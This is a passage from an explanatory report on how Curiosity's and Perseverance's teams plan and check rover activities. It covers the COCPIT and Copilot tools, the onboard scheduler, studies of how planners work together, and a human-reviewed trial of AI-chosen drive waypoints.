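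Staff did make some complaints about software in the interviews. They wanted better predictions of how much power and time activities would use, easier ways for scientists to prepare their parts of the plan, and a way to record the purpose of each activity for the next team. They also wanted better integration between the rover drivers' tool and the activity planning tool. Ensemble had set out to solve this kind of integration problem ten years earlier. It combined image browsing and planning in one application, but apparently did not include driving.

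### A shorter working day

In 2006, McCurdy and colleagues argued that future missions would need planning processes orders of magnitude more efficient than Spirit and Opportunity's. Curiosity's process fell short of that. It began with two eight-hour shifts, or 16 hours from new data to finished commands. The total fell to ten hours by the Pahrump Hills campaign in 2014 and to nine and a half by the following spring. In 2020, Hazelrig and colleagues put it at seven hours, with a single team.

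The process therefore became a little more than twice as fast in eight years. Gaines and colleagues credit both the team's experience and new ground software for the improvement up to 2015, and nobody has separated their effects. The total time also includes writing, simulating and reviewing the command sequences, so planning itself may have sped up by more or less.

Even a modest gain in planning speed could save sols, because the team could use the latest data on more days. Suppose the data arrive at 10:00 and the commands have to leave Earth by 18:00. A team that needs nine and a half hours to plan has to start without knowing where the rover's last drive ended, while one that needs seven can look at the new pictures first.

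## How are Perseverance's plans made and checked on the ground?

Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater on February 18, 2021. Its mission team aimed to do in five hours what had taken Curiosity's staff 16 hours at the start of that mission. To help, JPL and Ames put the activity plan in a web tool called COCPIT (Component-based Campaign Planning, Implementation, and Tactical), where scientists and engineers could edit it at the same time. NASA described COCPIT as its first web-based planning tool for a planetary mission.

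COCPIT grew out of Playbook, a web tool for astronauts' schedules from the Ames group that made SPIFe. Deliz, Connell and colleagues explain in *COCPIT* that the developers kept Playbook's timeline, constraints and support for several users at once, and added what a rover needs, such as models of power and data. They also kept a red line marking the current time, which astronauts use to follow their schedule and Perseverance's engineers use to see what the rover should be doing while they wait for its data. Bob Kanefsky, one of the developers, had worked on MAPGEN.

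### One plan, many editors

On earlier missions, a specialist who wanted to change a plan often had to ask the person running the planning tool, or edit a separate copy that somebody later merged into the main one. Deliz and colleagues considered this slow and prone to error. In COCPIT, everyone who has the plan open sees each edit immediately in their browser. If a camera specialist adds ten frames to a panorama, the people planning the drive can see that the panorama now takes longer.

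Each person's role determines what they can edit. The leads can add observations, change their times and group them. An instrument specialist can change the details of that instrument's activities, such as a camera's filters or target. Many users do several jobs, so they choose their role from a menu, and the system relies on their honesty. The roles therefore protect more against accidental edits than deliberate ones.

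Members of each subsystem's team often edit the plan at the same time during the first half of a shift, according to Deliz and colleagues, who do not say how many people this involves. When the team members finish, a lead locks the plan so that nobody can change it by accident after the final review. Kivrak, a student who took notes for the team during planning, describes a reconciliation meeting where everyone goes through the locked plan once more.

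The developers had designed COCPIT for remote use because rover scientists usually return to their own institutions after about 90 sols. Because of the pandemic, most of the team had to work remotely from the day of the landing.

The rover planners, who plan driving and arm movements, need more freedom than the shared plan allows because they may have to add, remove or reorder activities after studying the terrain. They take a snapshot of their part of the plan, work on it in their own tools, and upload the result for the others to see. Once the team approves it, COCPIT merges the differences into the main plan, which other people have probably changed in the meantime. The rover planners can repeat this as often as they like. MAPGEN's users could not return to an earlier tool as easily, and Curiosity's staff had asked for a better connection between the drivers' tool and the activity plan.

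### Building a sol from templates

Perseverance's planners usually start from components, which are templates for work the rover does often, rather than from single activities. A component for pictures taken after a drive, for example, contains one group of images for the rover planners and another for the scientists. Planners can move a group to another time, but the order of activities inside it is fixed. If they need something different, they can make a one-time component for that plan and later propose adding it to the component library.

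The components use an activity dictionary that records how long each activity takes, how much power it uses and how much data it produces. It also lists which parts of the rover need heating for the activity and what state the hardware must be in. The dictionary for Spirit and Opportunity left out much of this.

Planners can also attach a scientific goal to an activity. According to Schnadt (2022), these records help one shift brief the next, show progress toward the goals at each location, and show the scientists who receive the data why the rover collected it. Spirit and Opportunity's scientists had mostly neglected similar fields in their planning tool. COCPIT reduces the typing by letting users set a default campaign for a whole sol, but a default records less about why someone wanted a particular picture.

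Much of a sol's plan exists before the tactical shift begins. A separate team maintains a look-ahead plan for the next three to five sols that includes the communication sessions and the most important activities. At the end of its shift, this team "tears off" the next sol or sols and passes them to the tactical team. The tactical team uses the latest images to choose exact targets and routes, and changes the plan if the rover is not in the expected place or condition.

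### What the software checks

COCPIT checks each value that a user enters. If the activity dictionary allows a camera 1 to 20 frames and a user types 200, COCPIT shows an error and does not save the number. A valid change can still cause a problem elsewhere, so the software also recalculates the activity's length, energy and data.

COCPIT checks timing with a temporal constraint network that does a similar job to EUROPA's. Suppose a two-hour drive starts at 13:00, and the rover then needs 35 minutes to photograph its surroundings before a relay session at 16:00. The pictures would be ready at 15:35. If the rover planners choose a detour around sand that adds 45 minutes, the pictures will not be ready until 16:20, and COCPIT displays a warning. The team might start the drive earlier or take fewer pictures. It could also send the pictures in a later session, but then they might arrive too late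 for planning the next drive.

The pictures have to be taken before the relay session, and the session has to have room for their data. The rover sorts data into bins numbered from 1, the most urgent, to 100. COCPIT goes through the plan in order, adds the data from each activity and normally fills each relay session from bin 1 upward. If a session can carry 200 megabits, and bins 1 and 2 hold 150 and 100 megabits, 50 megabits from bin 2 have to wait. COCPIT shows a warning if data the team needs for the next shift will not fit.

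These predictions depend on how much data is already on board. The rover reports the true amount, but by the time the report arrives, the team is planning a later sol. COCPIT puts the reported value into the earlier plan, at the time it was correct, and recalculates everything that follows. This keeps a small error in one plan from growing over the next several.

COCPIT estimates the energy for each activity and sends the changes in power use to a separate program, which calculates the battery's lowest charge and the highest electrical current. As with MAPGEN, people decide what to cut when there is not enough energy.

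Another program, Copilot, works out when the rover's computer has to be on and adds the heating. Copilot also prepares plans for the rover's onboard scheduler, but the team has used it on the ground since landing. In the first part of the mission, planners gave each large block of activities an exact start time, much as APGEN's users had done, and Copilot checked whether those times were possible. For example, it would not schedule an activity if a camera had no time to warm up. People can work on a plan that contains conflicts in COCPIT, as they could in SPIFe, but Copilot does not allow conflicts in the schedule it produces. A companion program shows the scheduling steps and why an activity did not fit, an explanation that MAPGEN's users had badly wanted.

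Checking flight rules was the least automated part of the process. Hazelrig and colleagues recall that before the landing, software could check only about 60 of the roughly 800 rules, and each team had to check the rest by hand in its own way. They do not say how many rules the software checks now. Besides these rule checks, Copilot and the constraint network prevent or reveal many unsafe combinations.

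### From the plan to the rover

The rover cannot read an activity plan, so the team must still produce command sequences. Until October 2023, a master sequence controlled when those sequences ran, as on the earlier rovers. Hazelrig and colleagues report that normal operations have since used a plan file for the onboard scheduler instead. Software can translate COCPIT's plan more directly than it could translate the annotated spreadsheets used for Spirit and Opportunity.

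There are four ways to produce the sequence for an activity:

- The team uses a sequence that already exists.
- Software fills in the blanks in a template, such as the number of pictures.
- A script writes the sequence from the activity's settings.
- A specialist writes it with a separate tool, usually because it depends on images or a map of the terrain.

The team then simulates the commands before sending them. According to *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025), the simulator contains modules from the rover's flight software and starts from the state the rover last reported. It can therefore reveal problems that the activity plan doesn't show, though it relies on predicted temperatures and battery charge.

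The shift ends when the team gives the mission controller a document called the radsheet, which clears the commands for transmission. The team then strikes a gong in the operations room, according to NASA.

### Who decides, compared with 2004?

The closest equivalent to the TAP appears to be the Plan Integration Lead On Tactical (PILOT), who delivers the activity plan to the rest of the team. The PILOT's job differs from the TAP's because the specialists make many of the changes themselves.

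| Decision | Spirit and Opportunity in 2004 | Perseverance on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Details of an observation | Scientists and specialists, mostly before the plan reached MAPGEN | Specialists, in the shared plan |
| Which requests to include and when | The TAP, with MAPGEN's planner | The PILOT and the team, starting from the look-ahead plan |
| Heating and computer use | MAPGEN | Copilot |
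| What to do about a timing conflict | MAPGEN moved activities or blocked the change | People, after a warning from COCPIT |
| What to cut when energy is short | The TAP | The PILOT and the team |

COCPIT gives people more control during editing than MAPGEN did, and it gives that control to more people. MAPGEN's planner could select among competing requests and order them, while COCPIT mainly helps by showing many people the consequences of their own choices.

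In 2004, tactical planning took about 18 hours over three shifts. Pyrzak, Puncel and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Mars 2020 Ground Data System Architecture* that Perseverance's team had five hours to analyze the data, make the science decisions, choose targets and validate the commands. A camera team member wrote in The Planetary Society's *Mastcam-Z team blog* that nobody had run a rover mission this way before.

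The goal was ambitious even for the people who set it. Hazelrig and colleagues report that four months before landing, the team still needed over two hours to bundle a set of commands and had to repeat this step after each correction. Kivrak describes a planning day of about six hours. By March 2025, single-sol plans took just under six hours on average, about an hour less than in October 2023. The team had come close to its goal but had apparently not reached it.

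COCPIT probably helped, since people no longer had to wait for one another's edits, but these figures do not show how much. The team also had reusable components, new simulators and years of practice, and the people who prepare the look-ahead plan do part of the work before the tactical shift starts. Deliz and colleagues call COCPIT effective, but they developed it, and they give no measurements of time saved or errors avoided.

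### What planners said about working together

Several people can edit a plan at once and still disagree about what it should include. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who helped plan Mars missions to learn how planners could communicate their intentions to more autonomous spacecraft.

Six of the ten interviewees had worked on both Curiosity and Perseverance, and the other four only on Curiosity. Nine were from JPL, and seven were veterans of Mars missions. The interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes each and totaled about ten hours. The researchers transcribed them, labeled passages that described planning or negotiation, and looked for patterns shared by several people.

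The paper's subtitle refers to "operational trust", but the researchers did not measure trust. They also did not show the participants mock-ups of an autonomous system. They asked how people worked with one another, and sorted the answers into three kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Share of quotes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting scientists and engineers | 40% | Explaining to engineers why scientists want an observation |
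| Keeping planning on schedule | 31% | Narrowing the options before a decision |
| Keeping everyone informed | 28% | Updating people who missed the previous shift |

The percentages are consistent with a total of 89 quotes, which would mean the last two groups differ by only three quotes, so the ranking is much less informative than the descriptions. One coordinator who worked remotely followed four video calls at once to hear what each group was deciding. The mission teams created some of these coordinating jobs months after operations began, when they realized they needed them.

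Scientists work out what they want while they are planning. They begin with a rough idea of the opportunities and available resources, then revise it as new data arrive and engineers explain the limits. COCPIT suits this process better than a program that needs a complete list of goals at the start, because people can keep changing the plan until a lead locks it. However, the reasons for the changes may exist only in conversation.

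Chan and colleagues also suggest that operators will trust an autonomous system more if it assesses risks accurately, explains them clearly and takes account of the wider mission. This seems plausible, but the interviews did not test it. Perseverance had been on Mars for only eight months when the paper appeared, so most of what the participants knew must have come from Curiosity.

Members of the same group later watched Perseverance's team for five sols, about two years after operations began, and recorded what about 45 people said in the tactical and long-term planning rooms (Chan, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Soft Skills for Hard Missions*). They logged 1,085 exchanges and sorted the 585 relevant ones by purpose. Of these, 39 percent helped the team finish on time, 23 percent connected scientists and engineers, 20 percent dealt with morale and emotions, and 19 percent filled gaps in people's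 knowledge.

In some of these exchanges, people asked colleagues to confirm that they had entered a change correctly, even though everyone could see the same plan. In others, they explained how a tool or an algorithm worked. A person who knows the request has to confirm that a camera setting is the one the scientist wanted, because an automatic check can confirm only that the setting is within its permitted range.

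This is better evidence about daily work than the interviews, because the researchers did not have to rely on memory. But they did not measure workload or count mistakes, and five sols are too few to show whether teams that talked more made better plans. Several of the researchers worked at JPL, and Deliz and colleagues thank one of them, Basak Ramaswamy, for helping with COCPIT.

Later comments about trust come mostly from developers and concern scheduling on board the rover. Connell and colleagues add that extra features do not always improve software, because operators have to keep track of them under a deadline. This point also applies to ground tools.

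### Two drives with waypoints from an AI model

In December 2025, JPL tried using AI to choose the rover's route, which is a different task from scheduling when a drive happens and checking whether it fits with the sol's other activities. If a boulder field lies ahead, for example, a route planner might decide to pass it on the left and estimate that this will take two hours. The people working on the schedule then have to find those two hours between the arm work and the next relay session.

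Rover planners normally mark a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart, where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Between waypoints, Perseverance's AutoNav system finds its own way around obstacles. For two drives, JPL instead used Anthropic's Claude, a vision-language model (an AI model that can interpret both images and text), to choose the waypoints.

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) dates the drives to December 8 and 10 (sols 1,707 and 1,709). The AI model used high-resolution images from Mars orbit and data on the slope of the ground to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 meters on the first sol and 246 meters on the second.

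According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers first gave Claude information from their years of driving the rover. Claude assembled the route from ten-meter segments, criticized its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, the format COCPIT also uses to store its plans.

JPL and Anthropic describe the human contribution differently. JPL said in its release that the model created the route without input from human route planners. According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers reviewed the route and made minor changes. For example, the drivers adjusted the route at one narrow corridor because images taken from the ground showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. The model did not have those images, although JPL said it used the same imagery and data as human planners. The two accounts of the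 human contribution are consistent if JPL meant only that no person drew the first version.

Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Neither organization says how many problems the simulation found. The corridor is the only specific correction either reports, and it came from people looking at pictures.

The evidence on time saved is just as limited. Anthropic, which makes the model, reports that the engineers expect this method to halve route-planning time, but it does not say how long the task took with or without the model. JPL's release gives no figure. Faster route planning also might not shorten the shift by as much. If the drivers need two hours for the route while the instrument teams need two and a half hours for their own work, cutting the route to one hour would not let the team finish earlier.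 It would still give the drivers an hour for other work, such as comparing a second route.

The two drives show that the model could produce usable routes on real Martian terrain, after human review, but they are too few to show how often it would make a serious mistake. AutoNav also makes the waypoints harder to judge, because it can steer the rover around a rock that the model missed.

JPL does not seem to have made this a routine way to plan drives. In August 2026, Loupia wrote in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing the rover's routes. On October 11, Perseverance reached 45.22 kilometers, breaking Opportunity's record for the longest distance driven on another world. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) credits much of this to AutoNav, which the rover had used for over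 90 percent of the distance, but still describes rover planners on Earth as choosing the waypoints.

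## What changes when the rover reschedules its own day?

Since October 5, 2023, Perseverance's team has normally sent the rover a plan that lists activities and the conditions under which each may run, without fixing when each one starts. Software on the rover, which JPL calls the Onboard Planner, turns this plan into a schedule and makes a new one when the sol does not go as the team expected. The Onboard Planner and the tools on the ground make up a system called Simple Planner.

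### The cost of a fixed start time

*Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) explains the problem with fixed times. If an activity runs past its slot, the rover may have to cancel the next one and anything that depends on it. The team then has to work out where the plan broke off. Planners add margins that keep this to fewer than one plan in a hundred, but Curiosity's blocks of activities ended more than 20 percent early on average. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) gives a figure of 28 percent, also from research on Curiosity.

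When Perseverance waits for the next scheduled start time, it wastes energy as well as time. Its computer draws more power than the generator supplies, even when idle, so the battery recharges only while the rover sleeps. Setting heating times in advance also wastes energy, because people have to allow for a colder morning than the rover usually gets.

The onboard planner can change some parts of the sol but not others:

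| Part of the sol | With a fixed plan | With the onboard planner |
|---|---|---|
| Start times | Set on Earth | Any time within limits set on Earth |
| Order of activities | Set on Earth | Flexible, unless a constraint fixes it |
| Optional activities | None | Run if there is enough time and energy |
| Heating | Set on Earth | Adjusted to measured temperatures |
| Sleeping and waking | Set on Earth | Chosen on board |
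| Relay sessions | Set on Earth | Set on Earth |
| What an activity does | Set on Earth | Set on Earth |

### One activity at a time, without going back

The method has changed little since Rabideau and Benowitz (2017) described it in *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover*. Each time the onboard planner makes a schedule, it works like this:

1. Read the battery's charge and check which activities have finished, failed or are still running.
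2. Take the remaining activity with the highest priority.
3. For each of its constraints, find the periods when the constraint holds, and keep only the times when all of them hold.
4. Within those times, look for a start that also leaves room for heating and for waking the computer, without draining the battery too far or drawing too much power at once.
5. If there is one, put the activity there and update the predicted energy use. If not, leave the activity out.
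6. Go on to the next activity, without moving or removing any that already have a place.

Because of the last step, the planner can miss a schedule that would work. Suppose an hour of arm work can start at any time from 10:00 to 12:00, and a second hour of arm work, with lower priority, must start by 10:30. The planner puts the first at 10:00, so the arm is busy until 11:00 and the second cannot start in time. Both would fit if the second went first, an order MAPGEN's planner would have tried.

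Perseverance's computer is slow, so its planner does not backtrack. Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, gives the processor's speed as 133 megahertz, and it runs about 90 software tasks. Leaving out backtracking let the developers keep their conservative estimate of scheduling time to 60 seconds. On Mars, scheduling took an average of six seconds in the first year.

The planner makes a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes, when an activity fails and when one ends much earlier or later than expected. It also makes one about once an hour while the rover is awake. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports between 5 and 55 schedules per sol, averaging about 16. Between schedules, a simpler program checks about once a second whether the next activity can start early or has to wait. If an activity has to wait too long, the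 program cancels it.

### When a drive ends early

Suppose the rover starts a drive at 11:00 that should take two hours. It must then spend half an hour photographing its new surroundings, and the next relay session is at 16:00. The team has also added an optional 20-minute movie of dust devils, which may start between 13:00 and 15:00. The pictures and the movie both need the camera mast, so they cannot overlap. The first schedule starts the pictures at 13:00 and omits the movie because it would leave too little charge in the battery.

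The drive ends at 12:20. Under a fixed plan with a 20-minute margin, the rover would stay awake for an hour, take the pictures from 13:20 to 13:50 and go to sleep.

With the onboard planner, the early finish triggers a new schedule. The pictures only had to wait for the drive, so they now start at about 12:21 and end at 12:51. The planner then reconsiders the movie. Driving for 40 fewer minutes than expected has saved enough energy for it, so it runs from 13:00 to 13:20. Nothing else has to happen before the relay session, so the rover sleeps until shortly before 16:00. Even with the extra observation, it goes to sleep half an hour earlier than it would have without the planner.

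If the drive had instead ended 40 minutes late, the rover would have started the pictures at about 13:40 and probably skipped the movie, whereas with a fixed plan it might have lost the pictures.

With MAPGEN, people had to rerun the energy simulation after every change to the plan. The onboard planner recalculates the energy each time it makes a schedule, starting from the battery's measured charge.

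### Getting it into service

The team hoped to start using the planner 90 days after landing. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project paused in April 2020 and resumed in May 2022. The planner entered service about 930 sols after landing.

The team gave the onboard planner control gradually. In the first trial on Mars, in 2023, it ran the rover for about half an hour with dummy activities. In the second, it also handled relay sessions, heating and sleep, and in the third, it ran real activities for a whole sol. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, compares the first phase of regular use to an accordion because activities could start earlier or later but stayed in order. In the next phase, the planner could also change their order and add optional ones.

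Chien (2025) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* that by September 25, 2025, the planner had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols, about 93 percent of the sols since it entered service. It had made 10,688 schedules and run 11,864 activities that people had requested. The team returned to fixed plans only in special cases, such as safe mode, software updates and the period when the sun blocks communication with Mars.

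### What did the rover gain?

Before the landing, analysts estimated that the planner would shorten the planned mission of about 1,000 sols by about 70 sols. This forecast was never tested because the planner was not in use for the first 930 sols.

In its first year or so on Mars, the planner added nearly 800 meters of driving, according to Gaines. Individual drives gained tens of meters, and one gained 75. The rover had driven 13 kilometers under the planner by late January 2025, so the gain was roughly 6 percent. Gaines does not explain how the team calculated how far the rover would have driven with fixed plans.

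On sols 942 and 947, attempts to collect a rock sample failed. The planner shut the rover down instead of letting it wait out the rest of its slot. Moffi and colleagues report that this saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge, so the team could try again on the next sol, which would otherwise have been spent recharging.

Chien also describes an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, in which 96 percent of the optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 percent to the activities in the plans. This shows that the rover could do more than its plans allowed, and that the ground team's energy estimates were still too cautious. Better estimates might have let the team include these activities from the start.

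Some observations also improved. SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the arm, works best within a narrow range of temperatures. With fixed plans, it often got too warm because the team had allowed for a colder sol. Now its heating can start later, or the observation can begin as soon as the instrument is warm enough. In another case, an optional movie to look for dust devils ran two hours early, at a better time for seeing them.

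The planner cannot always use the energy it saves, because further savings are lost once the battery is full. Waldram also describes how, near full charge, the planner may keep the computer on to avoid overcharging, which drains the battery more than the rover's usual way of shedding surplus power.

All these figures come from people who built or operate the system, mostly in slides that give little detail about methods. Still, they are better evidence than the estimate of MAPGEN's benefits, because they rest on records of what the rover did. None of the accounts compares science done per sol before and after October 2023, although over 900 sols of earlier operations would provide a baseline.

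### Approving limits instead of a timeline

When the rover reschedules its own day, people on the ground approve a set of limits that allows many schedules, rather than a fixed plan that shows when every activity will start. For each activity, they specify when it may start, what has to happen first, which parts of the rover it needs and whether it is optional.

When the rover reschedules its own day, it becomes more important to specify when activities should happen. If a scientist needs pictures in the afternoon light but the plan allows them from 10:00 to 16:00, the rover will probably take them at 10:00. Hazelrig and colleagues tell operators to expect activities to start as early as allowed nine times out of ten. The software can aim for a preferred time, but the mission decided that this feature was not worth the effort of testing and supporting it. The scientist therefore has to ask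 for a narrower window, such as 13:30 to 14:30, much as MAPGEN's users approximated preferences with hard limits. Operators can also fix an activity at an exact time.

According to Hazelrig and colleagues, operators already knew what constraints they wanted, but it was difficult to get them to state them in advance. To give them practice, the mission had operators start entering the constraints in August 2023, while the rover was still following fixed plans.

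The team simulates the most likely version of the sol and deals with other problems if they arise. It originally thought it would have to simulate every way the sol might go, which Hazelrig and colleagues call simulating "the multiverse", and then change the plan to prevent the bad outcomes.

Hazelrig and colleagues defend this by pointing out that most sols can vary little. Many activities have to follow others or need daylight, and some cannot run together because they use the same equipment. The team also does not let the rover choose between very different sols, so it will not drill when people expect it to drive. The argument is reasonable for ordinary sols, but people still approve many schedules they have never seen.

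Afterward, the team also has to find out which schedule the rover followed. A program called AutoRML copies the original plan and replaces its times with those the rover reports. The team uses this version to understand the new data and starts the next simulation from it. Another tool, the SP Dashboard, shows how the schedule changed during the sol.

### Predicting the schedule with Copilot

Copilot, the scheduler on the ground, uses the same core method as the rover's onboard planner, so the team can see what the rover would do if activities took as long as expected. Like the onboard planner, Copilot does not backtrack. Computers on Earth are fast enough to do so, but the resulting schedule would mislead the team about what the rover would do.

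The arm example shows that a good schedule depends on the order of priorities. Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) say in *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* that Copilot sets priorities with a "squeaky wheel" method. The software makes a schedule, raises the priority of activities that did not fit, and tries again. In the arm example, the second activity does not fit at first, so it moves to the front and takes the 10:00 slot. The first activity then starts at 11:00, and both fit.

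An order that works when every activity takes the expected time may fail when a drive runs late. The developers therefore also used Monte Carlo simulation, testing priorities on many simulated sols with different durations. In 2022, Gaines and colleagues described this technique as a prototype, and the mission had not decided whether to use it. Accounts from after October 2023 describe Copilot and the simulation of a single likely sol, but do not mention Monte Carlo simulation as part of daily planning.

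The developers also built a display of these simulated sols, which showed how often an activity failed or changed places with another. Ramaswamy, Agrawal and colleagues (2019), in *Supporting Automation in Spacecraft Activity Planning with Simulation and Visualization*, report preliminary results suggesting that the display made operators more confident in the scheduler and more likely to adopt it. But confidence is useful only if it is justified, so a better test would be to have operators predict what the rover will do, with and without the display, and compare their predictions with what happens.

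### Finding out why an activity did not fit

When Copilot leaves out an activity, operators can open Crosscheck, a program that shows the schedule at each step and explains the failure. Its explanations are much shorter than MAPGEN's, which could run to hundreds of constraints. One reason is that the scheduler never moves an activity after placing it, so Crosscheck only has to explain why the new activity does not fit around the existing ones.

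Crosscheck first finds the point at which the activity stopped fitting. If 64 activities have higher priority, it schedules the first 32 and tries to add the failed activity. If the activity fits, the problem comes later, so Crosscheck tries 48; if not, it tries 16. Each attempt halves the range, so Crosscheck needs about six schedules instead of 64. The failed activity conflicts directly with the one whose addition first stops it from fitting.

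Crosscheck then looks for the smallest set of constraints that cannot all be met. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the first stage of scheduling considers seven types of constraint, including permitted start times, the order of activities and shared equipment. Crosscheck checks each type alone, then every pair, then every group of three, until it finds a conflict. In realistic plans, it has never had to go beyond groups of three, so it has checked at most 63 combinations.

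In one example from Yelamanchili and colleagues, an activity can't run during a relay session, but its permitted times conflict with that session. Operators can't move the session or make the activity compatible with it, so they have to allow the activity at other times. Crosscheck shows the reasons for the conflict, but in the 2020 version operators still had to work out the change themselves.

Energy shortages are harder to explain because every earlier activity contributes. Crosscheck lists those activities by energy used, largest first. In an example screen, heating the wheels is at the top with 836222.793762207 watt-seconds, which would be easier to read as about 232 watt-hours. The list can also mislead because it includes energy the rover used before it last fully charged its battery.

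The developers tested Crosscheck with its intended users every week. Agrawal and colleagues report that, in most cases, users could tell what to change just by reading the notes on the failed activity. Terms such as "valid intervals" confused people without a background in scheduling, and new users needed training. The developers do not say how many people took part, how often they were right or how long they took. But these users made plans and diagnosed real scheduling failures, and MAPGEN's developers never managed to arrange a test like that for their improved explanations.

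### Worries about handing over the schedule

Experienced operators expected the rover to use energy sensibly and were surprised when it didn't. For example, it may start an activity early in the morning, when heating takes longest, because the plan allows it. The team trained people to expect this and added a ground tool that narrows the permitted times to save energy. Hazelrig and colleagues also report that the system still used three power models that did not agree. Together with hidden workarounds for heating, this could make the rover seem to defy the laws of physics.

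Activities with little flexibility caused another problem. Suppose an observation has to start between 9:00 and 9:10, and heating the instrument is expected to take until 8:58. If a cold morning adds 15 minutes to the heating, the instrument is ready at 9:13 and the planner drops the observation. The ground software now looks for heated activities with less than 15 minutes of flexibility and makes the rover wake up and start heating 20 minutes earlier. This uses more energy, but operators don't have to spot the problem.

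Testing was difficult because a small change in temperature or duration could lead to a different schedule. Reich and Chien describe 182 test cases, most of which checked individual abilities, such as sleeping or responding to a failed activity. The team also tested with converted versions of fixed plans that the rover had already run. Because of the delay, it had data from about 500 sols, which would not have been available 90 days after landing, and it used this data in place of the formal Monte Carlo tests it had planned.

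Testing uncovered 59 problems, and six more had appeared in flight by February 2025. The planner works within the rover's existing protections. It starts the same kind of command sequences as before, and the rover checks its requests to sleep just as it checks commands from Earth. Of the 159 anomaly reports the mission filed between October 2023 and March 2025, 25 involved Simple Planner. Waldram writes that six of these concerned failed activities, most often because of flaws in the heating data. Such failures were rare, since the rover had run 7,810 requested activities by late January.

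Scientists worried that the new system would harm their observations, or that people would spend their time studying the planner instead of Mars. The developers met with the instrument teams every week from February to May 2023 and assured them that the rover would change only the timing of an observation, not its content, and only within limits the scientists set. SHERLOC's team needed tight limits because too much flexibility in heating could push the instrument outside its safe temperature range.

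The developers at first applied these limits strictly. The rover treats observations that operators group together as one activity, and a group could start only when every observation's window was open. If one observation was allowed from 10:00 to 12:00 and another from 11:00 to 13:00, the group could start only between 11:00 and 12:00. The developers feared losing the scientists' trust if they broke even one of these limits. But the science teams found the rule too restrictive and accepted a looser one that should respect their wishes about 99 percent of the time.

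The mission also prepared to stop using the planner. Managers agreed to reconsider using it if planning shifts for single sols kept lasting eight hours or more, and engineers expected to go back to fixed plans at the first sign of odd heating behavior. They had not gone back to fixed plans for ordinary planning by September 2025.
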